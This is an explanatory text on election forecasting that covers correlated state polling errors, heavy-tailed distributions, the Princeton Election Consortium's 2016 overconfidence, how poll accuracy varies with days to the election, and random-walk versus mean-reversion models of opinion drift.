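Suppose the shared and local errors each have a standard deviation of three points of margin. The total error in one state then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9) = 4.2 points, and the errors in any two states have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that a candidate leads by three points in each of ten equally large states and that the average margin across them decides the election. Averaging shrinks only the local error, so the average has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9/10) = 3.1 points, and the candidate has an 83% chance of winning the election. A forecaster who treated all of the error as local would get a standard deviation of 4.2/√10 = 1.3 points and a chance of 99%. Both calculations give the candidate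 a 76% chance in each state.

The outcome of a US presidential election depends on who wins each state, so forecasters simulate the election state by state. The computer draws a national error and an error for each state, works out who wins each state, adds up the electoral votes, and repeats this thousands of times. A candidate's win probability is the share of simulated elections that the candidate wins.

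In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) measured how correlations between states affect a real forecast. They used polls, economic data and prices from the betting site Polymarket to model ten competitive states in 2024. Their probability for a single state has the same form as the formula above, Φ of the expected margin divided by a standard deviation that depends on the days left. On 25 October, eleven days before the election, their model gave Donald Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. When they set the correlations to zero but kept his chance in each state the same, his overall chance rose to 96.8%.

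The underdog, Harris, needed several upsets at once. The model gave her an 11–12% chance in Pennsylvania, but if she won there, she was almost certain to win Michigan and Wisconsin. Without the correlations between states, a win in Pennsylvania would not have changed her odds in the other two. She was about as likely to win North Carolina as Pennsylvania, but a win there would have raised her odds in the states around the Great Lakes by less.

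The estimated correlations come from less than five months of a single campaign and rely partly on what bettors believed, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the effect is in the direction we would expect from the arithmetic. An underdog who must win three states, with a 25% chance in each, has a 1.6% chance overall if the states are independent and a 25% chance if they always vote the same way.

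Ignoring correlation can also understate the favourite's chances. A candidate who must win three states, with a 75% chance in each, has a 42% chance overall if the results are independent and up to 75% if they are correlated.

Readers of a published forecast can easily make the same mistake. In 2016, Nate Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. Multiplying these gives a 3.8% chance of winning both, but that treats the two states as independent. The site's model assumed they were correlated, so his chance of winning both could have been as high as 16.5%.

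Forecasters have few elections from which to estimate the correlations between states, so they also use judgement. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, started with how similar states were in their past votes and in characteristics such as education. They set negative correlations to zero, then added a constant to make all the states more correlated. They adjusted the details until the national and state swings looked reasonable, and used the same correlation pattern for drift and polling error.

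Soon after its release, the model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which its makers thought was too high. They fixed some bugs and raised the correlations between states, among other changes, but the figure only fell to 98%. *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog, concludes that the forecast was overconfident and attributes some of its problems with uncertainty to how it handled these correlations.

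If a forecaster sets the correlations between states too low but still wants a sensible amount of national uncertainty, the forecasts for individual states have to be too uncertain. Gelman and colleagues suspected FiveThirtyEight of this in September 2020. Its 95% interval for Biden's share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%, although he was at 52% in the polls there. It also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election even if he won California, a state so Democratic that winning it would almost certainly mean a national landslide for him.

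Forecasters who combine different kinds of evidence can also become overconfident if they ignore correlations in the data. On election day in 2016, Gelman and a collaborator, Kremp, updated a forecast using tallies of early votes, which seemed to confirm the polls. *Election forecasting updating error* (2016), a post on Gelman's blog, says that they had ignored correlations within the early-vote data, and that the agreement between the two sources gave them "a false feeling of near-certainty".

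### Larger errors than the normal curve allows

The normal curve treats very large errors as almost impossible. On 20 January 2025, the Canadian Conservatives were 23 points ahead with 98 days to go. With s at 0.3 and b at 4, the formula gives the Liberals about two chances in a million of winning more votes than the Conservatives, but they did. The value of s was too low for that campaign, though a forecaster couldn't have known this in January.

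One remedy is to replace the normal curve with a t-distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but heavier tails, so it gives more probability to extreme results. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes the tails heavier. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the Liberals' chance becomes about 1%, which still looks too low but is thousands of times higher than under the normal curve. The change barely affects an ordinary race. The candidate three points ahead with 100 days left has a 70% chance instead of 73%.

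Gelman (2020) recalls in *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* that The Economist's team tried a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom when Biden's chance of winning was about 85%. It made little difference, so they kept the normal curve. By late October Biden's chance had risen to 95%, and the shape of the tails had begun to matter.

Their model seemed to need heavier tails, at least for individual states. When Morris fitted it to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the 95% intervals, according to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, another post on Gelman's blog. A couple of results missed the forecast by three or four standard deviations. Under a normal curve, a miss of four standard deviations happens about once in 16,000 tries.

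Adding heavy tails to each state separately weakens the correlations between states, yet a large surprise is more believable if it affects many states together. In one of FiveThirtyEight's 2020 simulations, Biden won every state except New Jersey. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), also on Gelman's blog, conjectures that independent, heavy-tailed state errors were responsible.

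### The Princeton forecast of 2016

The Princeton Election Consortium, a site run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave Clinton a 98–99% chance of beating Trump in the last days of the 2016 campaign. Other forecasters also favored her, but less strongly. The lowest high-profile estimate was 71%, according to a review of that year's polling by Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018). Wang's method was close to the formula in this section, so we can see exactly where the extra confidence came from.

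Wang reduced the state polls to a single number, the "Meta-Margin", which serves as m. It is how far every poll would have to move in the same direction to make the Electoral College a toss-up. He then assumed a size for the error in the Meta-Margin and used a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert the margin and its error into a probability.

In August the important assumption was how far opinion might drift before the vote. Wang had started with a standard deviation of six points, typical of campaigns since 1952, but cut it to three because campaigns since 1996 had been steadier. Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016) shows that, with the Meta-Margin at 5.5 points, this change raised Clinton's chance of winning from 78% to 92% if opinion drifted at random. Wang thought the best objection to the smaller figure was that 20.5% of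 voters were undecided or backing a third party, compared with 9.5% in 2012. In earlier years with a strong third-party candidate, the standard deviation had ranged from four to 14 points.

By November there was hardly any time left for drift, so the forecast depended on b. Two days before the vote, when the Meta-Margin was 2.6 points, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that the calculation assumed an average error of less than one point on election eve. His final snapshots in past years had come within a few electoral votes of the result, and by one measure the polls' average error over six presidential elections was 0.6 points. He wrote that an error of five points against the front-runner in all the state polls would have no precedent in the data he could see.

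In the same post, Wang accepted that an error of 1.1 points was more reasonable and would lower Clinton's chance to 95%, but he didn't want to change the calculation so late. He did use 1.1 points on election day, in *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016). The Meta-Margin had fallen to 2.2 points, and Clinton's chance was 93%.

The polls were wrong by much more than that. Polling averages on Votamatic, political scientist Drew Linzer's site, had Clinton ahead by two points in Florida and North Carolina, five in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and seven in Michigan. Trump won all five states, and nearly all the polling errors across the country understated his support. The next day Wang (2016), in *Looking ahead*, wrote that he had misjudged the correlated error "by a factor of five", and that this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower odds elsewhere. In December he added on the Princeton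 Election Consortium site that FiveThirtyEight had assumed an error of about four points. FiveThirtyEight's margins were very similar to his, but it gave Clinton only about a 70% chance.

Applying Wang's method to the final Meta-Margin of 2.2 points shows how much depended on this one assumption:

| Assumed error (points of margin) | Clinton's chance, t-distribution | Clinton's chance, normal curve |
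|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% |
| 4 | 69% | 71% |

Wang used heavy tails as a precaution against surprises. They helped a little, but not enough to make up for setting b several times too low.

In a later email, published on the Princeton Election Consortium site, Wang said that an error of two points would have put Clinton at 68%, "which seems about right". The 68% figure seems to be a slip, because the post gives the final Meta-Margin as 1.1 points, which was actually the assumed error. With the Meta-Margin at 2.2 points, an error of two points gives 82%, and an error of about four points is needed to get close to 68%.

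Wang set the error in the spring, when it seemed a minor detail. It was minor then, because months of drift lay ahead and adding an error of one point to a drift of six barely changes the total. He forgot to revisit it, and by October he felt it was too late to change. A forecaster can easily miss a bad value of b early in a campaign, because b becomes the main source of error only as the election approaches.

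The steadiness of the 2016 polls didn't rule out a shared error either. Wang argued that watching the Meta-Margin over time would reveal the errors that states had in common. It does reveal changes that affect many states together, but not a constant error. If the polls overstate a candidate by three points all year, the error doesn't move the Meta-Margin. Only past results can show that kind of error, and six presidential elections are too few to rule out a large one.

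## How well polls have predicted results at each distance from election day

The formula in the last section assumes that the expected final margin equals today's polling lead and that opinion drifts at a known rate. Past elections can test both assumptions. They also let a forecaster estimate the likely polling error without modeling how opinion moves before the vote. If polls taken 100 days before past elections have usually missed by a certain amount, a forecaster can expect polls taken 100 days before the next one to miss by about as much.

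### The timeline method

It is hard to study how opinion moves by following the polls through each campaign, because most campaigns have no poll on most days and sampling error is usually larger than any real change from one day to the next. In 2002 the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson avoided these problems by comparing many elections at the same distance from election day. They took the polls from a given number of days before each election, compared them with the results, and repeated this for every other distance.

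In *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson (2017) average the available polls for each day of each election. If a day has no poll, they draw a straight line between the nearest earlier and later ones. For example, a candidate on 50% in a poll two days earlier and 55% in a poll eight days later gets a reading of 51%. In their data from 45 countries, 92% of days had no poll, so they filled in most of the readings this way. A forecaster can't do this during a campaign, because the later poll hasn't happened yet. The method therefore makes early polls look slightly more informative than they were at the time.

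There are two ways to measure how well the readings match the results. The raw error is the average gap between poll and result, ignoring direction. It shows how wrong someone would have been who read the polls as a forecast. The other way is to fit a straight line through all the elections at that horizon:

result = a + b × poll + error

The number b is the slope, and the typical size of the leftover error (its root mean square) is the regression error.

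Suppose that early polls in four elections had a candidate at 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%, and that the results were 55%, 52.5%, 47.5% and 45%. The raw error averages 3.75 points. But each result is half as far from 50% as the poll was, so a regression line with a slope of 0.5 fits all four exactly and the regression error is zero. A forecaster who knew this pattern could have predicted every result by halving the polling lead.

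A slope of 1 means that polling leads carry over to election day in full, on average. With a slope of 0.8, a ten-point lead should shrink to eight. With a slope of zero, the polls contain no information about the result, and the best forecast is the average of past results.

### US presidential elections

In US presidential elections, early polling leads have shrunk a lot by election day. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, used polls from 1952 to 2000 to fit a separate line relating the polls to the final vote for each of the last 200 days of the campaign. The slope was below 0.4 at 200 days and rose to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign. A ten-point lead in mid-April was therefore worth less than four points in November. Early polls also tended to understate support for the president's party, especially in the summer.

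Random noise in polls flattens a slope, but it can explain little of the flattening here. According to Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections*, presidential results vary so widely between elections that sampling error accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in the polls. A later section covers why early polling leads shrink.

Knowing the slope improves forecasts. Erikson and Wlezien forecast each election from 1988 to 2004 by adjusting the polls with lines fitted only to earlier elections. Averaged over roughly the last 200 days of each campaign, the error was 4.5 points of vote share for the raw polls and 2.1 points after the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the error in all five elections, and most in 1996, when the raw polls greatly exaggerated Bill Clinton's win.

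The adjusted polls were also slightly more accurate than the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results. Market prices had missed the vote share by 2.4 points on average. Some scholars had concluded that traders knew something pollsters didn't, because those prices were much more accurate than the raw polls. But they were comparing market forecasts with polls that only measured opinion at the time they were taken.

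In the last section, a candidate with a three-point polling lead and 200 days to go had a 70% chance of winning. If the slope at that distance is 0.4, the expected final margin is 1.2 points. With the same standard deviation of 5.8 points, the chance of winning drops to 58%.

*The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) extended the record to 2008, with nearly 2,000 national polls from 15 elections. Polls from the beginning of the election year had virtually no predictive power. By mid-April, the eventual winner led in the polls in 11 of the 15 races. That is only modestly better than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time. At the end of the campaign, the correlation between polls and results was 0.98. Given how widely the results varied, that still implies a typical miss of just over one point of vote share, or more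 than two points of margin.

Journalists often prefer to count how often the candidate ahead in the polls went on to win. Gallup's *Since 1952, Pre-Convention Leader Has Won 12 of 15 Elections* (2012) uses Gallup's own polls from just before the party conventions and lists 1988, 1992 and 2004 as the exceptions. *Do Early Polls Accurately Predict Election Results?* (Draeger, 2024) reports a lower success rate from Wlezien, who said in June 2024 that the candidate ahead a few weeks before the conventions had lost in five of 18 elections, but that whoever was ahead after Labor Day, in early September, had won the popular vote every time.

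That record ended five months later. Kamala Harris led Donald Trump by 3.0 points in FiveThirtyEight's national average on 5 September 2024 and by 2.6 points on 7 October, according to Brookings' *Where does the presidential election stand today* (2024). Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. This reversal was not very unusual, because a three-point polling lead two months before the vote is weak evidence of who will win. The earlier record had included several landslides that were easy to call in September.

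### Whether waiting for later polls helps

Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien (2020), in *Election Forecasting*, tried to find out how much a forecaster gains by waiting for later polls. They used more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. Their "optimal" horizon is the earliest point from which polls are no longer clearly worse than those on the eve of the vote. To find it, they put a 95% confidence interval around the average error for each day and looked for the day after which the lower end of the interval always stays below the error on the eve.

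For US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, the raw error on the eve was 2.5 points and the regression error was 3.0. Jennings and colleagues also worked out how much earlier one could forecast by accepting some extra error:

| Extra error accepted (points) | Optimal horizon by raw error | Optimal horizon by regression error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 48 days |
| 0.5 | 14 days | 86 days |
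| 1.0 | 19 days | over 200 days |
| 2.0 | 89 days | over 200 days |

Jennings and colleagues prefer the regression error for forecasting. From the half-point row, they conclude that "almost no more precision can be gained by waiting" once the election is three months away.

Adding half a point to the standard deviation changes the odds only slightly. If a candidate has an expected share of 52%, raising it from 3.0 to 3.5 points lowers the win probability from 75% to 72%. But the true increase may be larger than half a point, and the 16 elections in the table are too few to prove whether it is.

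With 16 independent elections and normally distributed misses, the 95% interval around an average error extends roughly a third of the way down to zero. For an average error of 3.8 points, the lower end would be about 2.5. Polls taken at some earlier point could therefore miss by 50% more than polls on the eve of the election without the data clearly showing that they were worse. The study's actual intervals differ somewhat, partly because it counts the two candidates in each race separately even though their errors are linked.

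Under this definition, having fewer elections to study widens the intervals and makes the "optimal" horizon earlier, although nobody knows any more about the result. This may be why, across all countries, the basic raw-error test puts the horizon at ten days before presidential elections and only six days before legislative ones, even though early polls are much less accurate in presidential elections.

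The regression results for long horizons are also less impressive than they look. The Democratic share of the two-party vote from 1952 to 2012 had a standard deviation of just under six points, so someone who ignored the polls and predicted the average result every time would typically have missed by about six points. Regression error starts no higher than roughly that level, so it has less room to fall than raw error does as the election approaches.

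A better test is to compare early and late polls in the same elections. Jennings and colleagues did this for five elections between 2015 and 2017, using raw error and each country's own optimal horizon, which ranged from six to 18 days:

| Election | Error at the optimal horizon (points) | Error on the eve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UK general election, 2015 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| US president, 2016 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
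| US House, 2016 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| French president, first round, 2017 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| UK general election, 2017 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Waiting reduced the error in four of the five elections and cut the average error from 2.8 points to 2.2. Jennings and colleagues call such gains small. If the errors follow a normal curve, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote would see their chance of winning rise from 72% to 77%. That increase is modest, but it comes from waiting less than two weeks on average, and five elections are too few to settle the matter.

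These errors are in each party's share of the vote, and doubling them would exaggerate the error in the margin. The 2016 presidential polls missed each candidate's share by 2.8 points on average, but the final national averages missed the margin by only one or two points. This is probably because of undecided voters. If a poll has the candidates at 45% and 42% and they finish with 48% and 46%, it has understated both, but the margin is off by one point.

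### Britain in 2017

The British election of June 2017 is the clearest exception that Jennings and colleagues discuss. The Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, called the election seven weeks ahead, when her party had a large polling lead. Labour gained so much support during the campaign that the Conservatives finished only 2.4 points ahead and lost their majority. Jennings and colleagues describe a "near twenty-point surge" in the polls, unprecedented in Britain since the Second World War.

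Based on British elections from 1945 to 2010, the optimal horizon was 13 days before the vote. In 2017, a forecaster who stopped reading polls at that point would have been off by an average of 3.7 points for the two main parties. Waiting until the eve of the election would have cut the error by a third. Stopping earlier would have made the error larger, because the polls were far from the result for most of the last 200 days. For legislative elections in general, the regression test with half a point of tolerance gives a horizon of 139 days. For the 2017 British election, that was 20 January, almost three months before Theresa May announced the vote.

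Ninety-eight days before the 2025 Canadian election, Éric Grenier's polling average missed the two main parties' vote shares by a mean of nearly 13 points, several times the usual error for a legislative election that far ahead.

Campaigns like these barely affect an average taken over hundreds of elections, so the average error at a given distance from election day can be small even though large errors are still possible. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often large errors happen, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the favourite's chance of losing.

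### Presidents and parliaments

Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, extended the data to 351 elections in 45 countries, up to 2017. The raw error was close to four points between 200 and 150 days before the vote, about three points at 50 days, and just under two on the eve. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024), which made monthly forecasts of past US races, also found that errors shrink as the vote approaches, and that they tend to be larger in races for senator and governor than for president.

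Long before election day, polls predict legislative elections better than presidential ones. With 200 days to go, polls missed by an average of 3.3 points in legislative elections and 5.9 in presidential ones. Most of this gap closed by election day, much of it in the last 50 days. The usual explanation is that people voting for a legislature are mainly choosing between parties they have known for years, while a presidential candidate may be unfamiliar until the campaign is under way.

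Part of the gap is arithmetic, though, because legislative elections often include many small parties, and a party on 8% can't lose ten points. Jennings and Wlezien found in 2015 that support settles early for small parties and for old parties, but keeps changing for large or new ones. A forecaster following two large parties in a parliamentary system should therefore expect bigger errors than the legislative average.

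*The Timeline of Elections* (2015), a summary on the website of the American Journal of Political Science, reports a similar difference in regression error, which was about four points for parliamentary elections and six for presidential ones 200 days before the vote. The voting system seems to matter much less, since polls were only slightly more predictive under proportional representation than in countries where the candidate with the most votes wins each district.

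The contrast also appears with a tolerance of half a point, which extends the optimal horizon by regression error to 139 days for legislative elections but only 48 for presidential ones. By raw error, the horizons are 39 and 18 days. Sample sizes also affect these figures, but the legislative group is the larger one and has the longer horizon, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

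Early in the election year, generic-ballot polls for US congressional elections predict the result better than presidential polls do, but by the end they predict it less well. British polls start to be informative years before the vote, which makes the 2017 election more surprising.

### How fast opinion drifts

These records can be used to estimate s, the standard deviation of one day's drift. If drift and polling error are independent, their variances add, so subtracting the error variance on election eve from the error variance at a longer horizon gives the variance due to drift. For presidential elections in all countries, the regression error is about 6 points at 200 days and 3.7 on election eve. The standard deviation of drift over 200 days is then √(6² − 3.7²) = 4.7 points of vote share. Dividing by √200 gives 0.33 points a day, or about 0.7 points of margin in a two-candidate race.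 That is more than twice the 0.3 used in the last section.

A daily s of 0.3 fits recent American campaigns better than 0.6. Sam Wang drew a figure of three points of drift from campaigns since 1996, which corresponds to a daily s of 0.3 over the roughly 90 days from August to the vote. The six points typical since 1952 correspond to 0.6.

Individual campaigns vary far more than this. Over the last 70 days, the polls moved by about three points of vote share in 1988 and about nine in 1976. The table below gives daily rates for these and some recent changes, calculated by dividing each change in the margin by the square root of the number of days. Each rate is the value of s that would make the change exactly one standard deviation.

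| Campaign | Period | Change in margin (points) | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 1976 | Last 70 days | 18 | 2.2 |
| US president, 1988 | Last 70 days | 6 | 0.7 |
| US president, 2024 | 18 July to 5 September | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| US president, 2024 | 5 September to 7 October | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Canada, 2025 | Last 98 days | 25 | 2.6 |
| US House, 2026 | June to late October | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Each row is a single draw, so no row is a good estimate of s by itself. Several of the campaigns are well known because opinion moved so much, so an average of the column would be too high. The Canadian figure compares polls with the result, so it includes some polling error. Part of the 2026 change may come from comparing different sets of polls.

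### Whether campaigns have become steadier

In July 2024, forecasters disagreed publicly about which past elections to use when estimating how far the polls might move. FiveThirtyEight, then led by G. Elliott Morris, used campaigns going back to 1948. Nate Silver objected that polls had become "much less 'swingy'" because few voters in such a polarized country were still persuadable. *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, identifies this as the central disagreement. In *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), written a day earlier, Gelman asked whether anyone should have given Michael Dukakis a 75% chance when he had 52% of the two-party vote in the 1988 polls, since he went on to lose decisively. The Economist's model gave Trump a 75% chance on similar numbers in 2024, which largely meant assuming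 that such swings no longer happened.

Decent evidence suggests that American campaigns have become steadier. Candidates gained an average of 7.2 points in the polls after their party's convention between 1976 and 2000, but 1.8 points from 2004 to 2020, according to figures from Silver and Eli McKown-Dawson in Townhall's *Nobody's Calling London* (2024). Draeger found that whoever led the polls at the start of the election year won the popular vote in each of the five elections before 2024, whereas polls that early had been almost useless over the longer period from 1952.

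Polls also moved very little in the autumn of 2024. Between early September and early October, Harris's lead fell by 0.4 points in FiveThirtyEight's average and rose by 0.4 in RealClearPolitics', so the direction of the change was unclear. The Republican pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson (2024) compared the campaign with the previous three and found remarkably little movement, but said polling methods might explain part of this. For instance, many pollsters now weight by past vote, which may hide some real swings along with the false ones.

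One quiet month is weak evidence that polls are stable. If s is 0.3, the margin should move by 0.4 points or less over 32 days about one time in five. The polls had also moved a lot earlier that summer. On 18 July, Trump was 2.6 points ahead of Joe Biden in FiveThirtyEight's average. Biden withdrew three days later, and by 5 September Harris was three points ahead. Anyone forecasting the winning party in July needed to allow for such a swing, even if it came from the change of candidate rather than from voters changing their minds. A value of s taken from quiet campaigns would have made a swing that large look unlikely.

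The main problem is the small number of recent elections. Wang's figure of three points came from the five campaigns between 1996 and 2012. If changes over a campaign follow a normal curve, a standard deviation estimated at three points from five campaigns has a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 7.4 points, and the older figure of six is well inside that range. The smaller convention bounces make a real decline in volatility more plausible than this calculation alone would suggest, but they don't show how large the decline is.

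In a close race, the choice of s changes the odds only moderately. A candidate three points ahead with 100 days left has a 73% chance of winning if s is 0.3 and a 66% chance if it is 0.6. The odds for a candidate with a large lead depend more on how often campaigns swing as much as Canada's did. Suppose nine campaigns in ten have an s of 0.3, the tenth has an s of 2, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a campaign will be. With 100 days left and a shared polling error of four points, a candidate ten points ahead then has a 95% chance of winning, compared with 98% if every campaign has an s of 0.3, so the risk of losing more than doubles.

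## Whether opinion wanders or returns to a predictable level

The win-probability formula treats opinion as a random walk, which makes today's polling lead the best guess of the final margin. But early polling leads in US presidential elections have usually shrunk, which a random walk doesn't explain. Many political scientists think opinion instead tends to return to a level that forecasters can estimate before the campaign starts. A candidate polling above that level should expect to lose ground, and may be more likely to lose than to win even while leading.

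### The puzzle of the 1988 campaign

At one point in 1988 the Democratic candidate for president, Michael Dukakis, led George Bush by 17 points in the polls, but Bush won by eight. Most of this 25-point change, which was about as large as the one in Canada in 2025, came before September. Many journalists concluded that Bush had won because he attacked Dukakis and Dukakis campaigned badly.

Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, were puzzled that polls varied so much when forecasters could already predict presidential results to within a few points, months ahead. The forecasts used fundamentals such as the state of the economy and took no account of the campaign. If campaign events moved voters as much as the polls suggested, these forecasts should have failed.

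Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, a chapter from 1994, compared three of these forecasts with polls from about the same time. The political scientist Steven Rosenstone had made the forecasts for 1984 and 1988, and they made the one for 1992 themselves. The errors are in points of the two-party vote:

| Election | Date of the information used | Error of the fundamentals forecast | Average error of the polls |
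|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mid-July | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1988 | Early September | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1992 | Early September | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Errors this small are partly luck. Gelman and King gave Bill Clinton an 85% chance in 1992, with an expected share of 53.1%, which implies a standard deviation of about three points. A forecast that uncertain will land within 0.3 points of the result only about one time in 12. Other forecasters did much worse that year. Rosenstone's 1988 forecast also came after most of the swing to Bush, although it didn't use polls. Even so, a method that left out the campaign was more accurate than the polls in all three elections.

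### Why the polls moved

Gelman and King tested several possible explanations using more than 67,000 interviews from 49 polls in 1988, along with national polls going back to 1952.

Sampling error was typically about four points, too small to explain why the polls often moved by 10 or 20. Question wording didn't explain the swings either. Two polls in June 1988 asked about the election in such different ways that 15% of respondents were undecided in one and 60% in the other, but Bush's support among those who named a candidate was similar in both.

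The poll swings in 1988 also don't seem to have come from people hiding their preference when the other side was doing well. If they had, more Republicans should have called themselves undecided during the Democratic convention, and more Democrats during the Republican one, but the undecided share rose and fell together in both parties. This test covers only people who agreed to an interview, and the Xbox panel of 2012 suggested that supporters of a struggling candidate often don't take part. Uneven participation probably wasn't the main cause in 1988, though, because the proportions of respondents who identified with each party stayed roughly constant.

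The share of undecided voters did not fall over the campaign, and Bush gained among Democrats as well as Republicans. His gains therefore did not come simply from Republicans who were undecided in the summer and backed him by the autumn.

They preferred the explanation that voters learn their "enlightened preferences" only late in the campaign. Most people have little reason to study the candidates in July, so if a pollster calls, they answer sincerely from whatever they happen to know. By November they have learned where the candidates stand, and they choose according to their party, their ideology and the state of the economy. The campaign matters because it gives them this information, but if both sides campaign about equally well, its details make little difference to the result.

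In 1988, for example, Dukakis looked fairly conservative next to his last rival for the nomination, Jesse Jackson, who was well to his left. A note in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable* reports that the share of the public who saw Dukakis as a liberal rose from 35% in July to 51% in October, while the share who saw Bush as a conservative rose only from 54% to 59%.

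The party conventions are more evidence that early answers are poorly informed. Between 1964 and 1992, support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one Democratic convention. Voters knew that the conventions were coming and who the nominees would be. If they had allowed for what they were about to hear, only surprises would have changed their minds.

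None of this directly measures what voters knew, and Gelman and King wrote that they could not prove their conclusion. They also limited it to contests like presidential elections, which are long and well covered and have two sides with roughly equal resources. They did not expect it to hold in primaries, where the candidates often agree on the main issues, or in races where one side has far more money.

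### Two models of drift

Under the random walk, each day's change in the margin lasts until election day. The expected final margin is therefore today's margin, m, and drift has a variance of s²h, where s is the standard deviation of a day's change and h is the number of days left.

Under mean reversion, opinion has a level, L, and moves part of the way back towards it each day:

margin tomorrow = L + r × (margin today − L) + random step

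Here r is the fraction of the gap that remains after one day. It is slightly below 1, and setting it to exactly 1 gives the random walk. The half-life, the time opinion takes to close half the gap, is easier to think about. For a half-life of 50 days, r is 0.986.

After h days, the fraction of today's gap that remains is rʰ. Random steps fade in the same way, so a shock early in the campaign has little effect on the result. This gives:

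expected final margin = L + rʰ × (m − L)

variance of drift = s² × (1 − r²ʰ) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the fundamentals point to a one-point defeat for the candidate who has a three-point polling lead with 100 days to go. Then m is 3 and L is −1, a gap of four points. If the half-life is 50 days, a quarter of the gap remains on election day, so the expected final margin is −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 and the candidate has a 50% chance of winning. Under a random walk with the same polling error, the chance is 73%.

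Mean reversion also reduces the uncertainty. With s at 0.3, drift over the 100 days has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 under the random walk. That figure barely grows over longer periods, because old shocks fade about as fast as new ones arrive.

If the polling lead stays at three points all year, the two models give these odds, with a shared polling error of four points:

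| Days left | Expected final margin, mean reversion | Win probability, mean reversion | Win probability, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.8 | 43% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 50% | 73% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 59% | 75% |
| 30 | 1.6 | 65% | 76% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 77% | 77% |

The time left matters much more under mean reversion, where the candidate's chance of winning rises by 34 percentage points over the 200 days because a polling lead that lasts into November has less time to disappear. Under the random walk, the chance rises by seven points.

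Mean reversion can also help the candidate who is ahead. If L were 5 instead of −1, the expected margin at 100 days would be 4.5 points and the win probability 85%.

These calculations treat L as known, but forecasters have to estimate it. Suppose their estimate has a standard deviation of four points. With 100 days left, opinion will close three quarters of the gap to the true level, so the error in L adds a standard deviation of three points to the forecast. Drift raises the total to about 3.5 points, which is more than under the random walk. Mean reversion therefore justifies more confidence only if forecasters are fairly certain of the level.

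Canada in 2025 shows how much the choice of level can matter. With the Conservatives 23 points ahead and 98 days to go, the Liberals had about two chances in a million of winning more votes under a random walk. If a forecaster had instead expected opinion to return, with a half-life of 50 days, towards the 2021 result, when the Conservatives won the popular vote by 1.1 points, the expected Conservative margin would have been 6.7 points and the Liberals' chance about 6%. But the fundamentals gave good reason to expect a better Conservative result than in 2021. With the level set at a Conservative lead of ten points, the Liberals' chance would have been about 0.1%.

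The level can come from polls instead of fundamentals. Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?* explains that, for the 2016 US election, Sam Wang estimated it from the average of that year's state polls and combined it with a random-drift calculation. This steadies the forecast without economic data, but it can't correct a polling error that lasts all year.

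### Testing mean reversion on individual voters

During the 1988 campaign, race and ideology became better predictors of how people said they would vote. This is consistent with voters settling into predictable positions. But a campaign could produce the same pattern by persuading voters that certain issues matter, and a different campaign might have made income or region more important. Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004), in *What Does “Do Campaigns Matter?” Mean?*, acknowledged this problem when they found a similar pattern in 2000. They avoided it by using the voting pattern of the previous election, which the new campaign could not have influenced.

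Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, applied this test to the campaigns of 2000, 2004 and 2008. For 2004, for example, it works as follows:

1. Take a survey from just before the 2000 election and estimate how strongly each characteristic predicted the vote. The characteristics were sex, race, age, education, income, region, religiosity, party identification and ideology.
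2. Use those weights to give each person interviewed in 2004 a score for how likely they would have been to vote Republican under the 2000 pattern.
3. Divide the 2004 interviews into batches of about 600 by date. In each batch, estimate how strongly the score predicts the person's stated choice.

The last step gives each batch a coefficient, which is 1 if the old pattern applies at full strength and 0 if it is useless. Under mean reversion, the coefficient should rise towards 1 as the election approaches.

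It rose in all three campaigns:

| Campaign | Interviews | Coefficient in early April | Coefficient just before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26,931 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2004 | 35,698 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 2008 | 23,841 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

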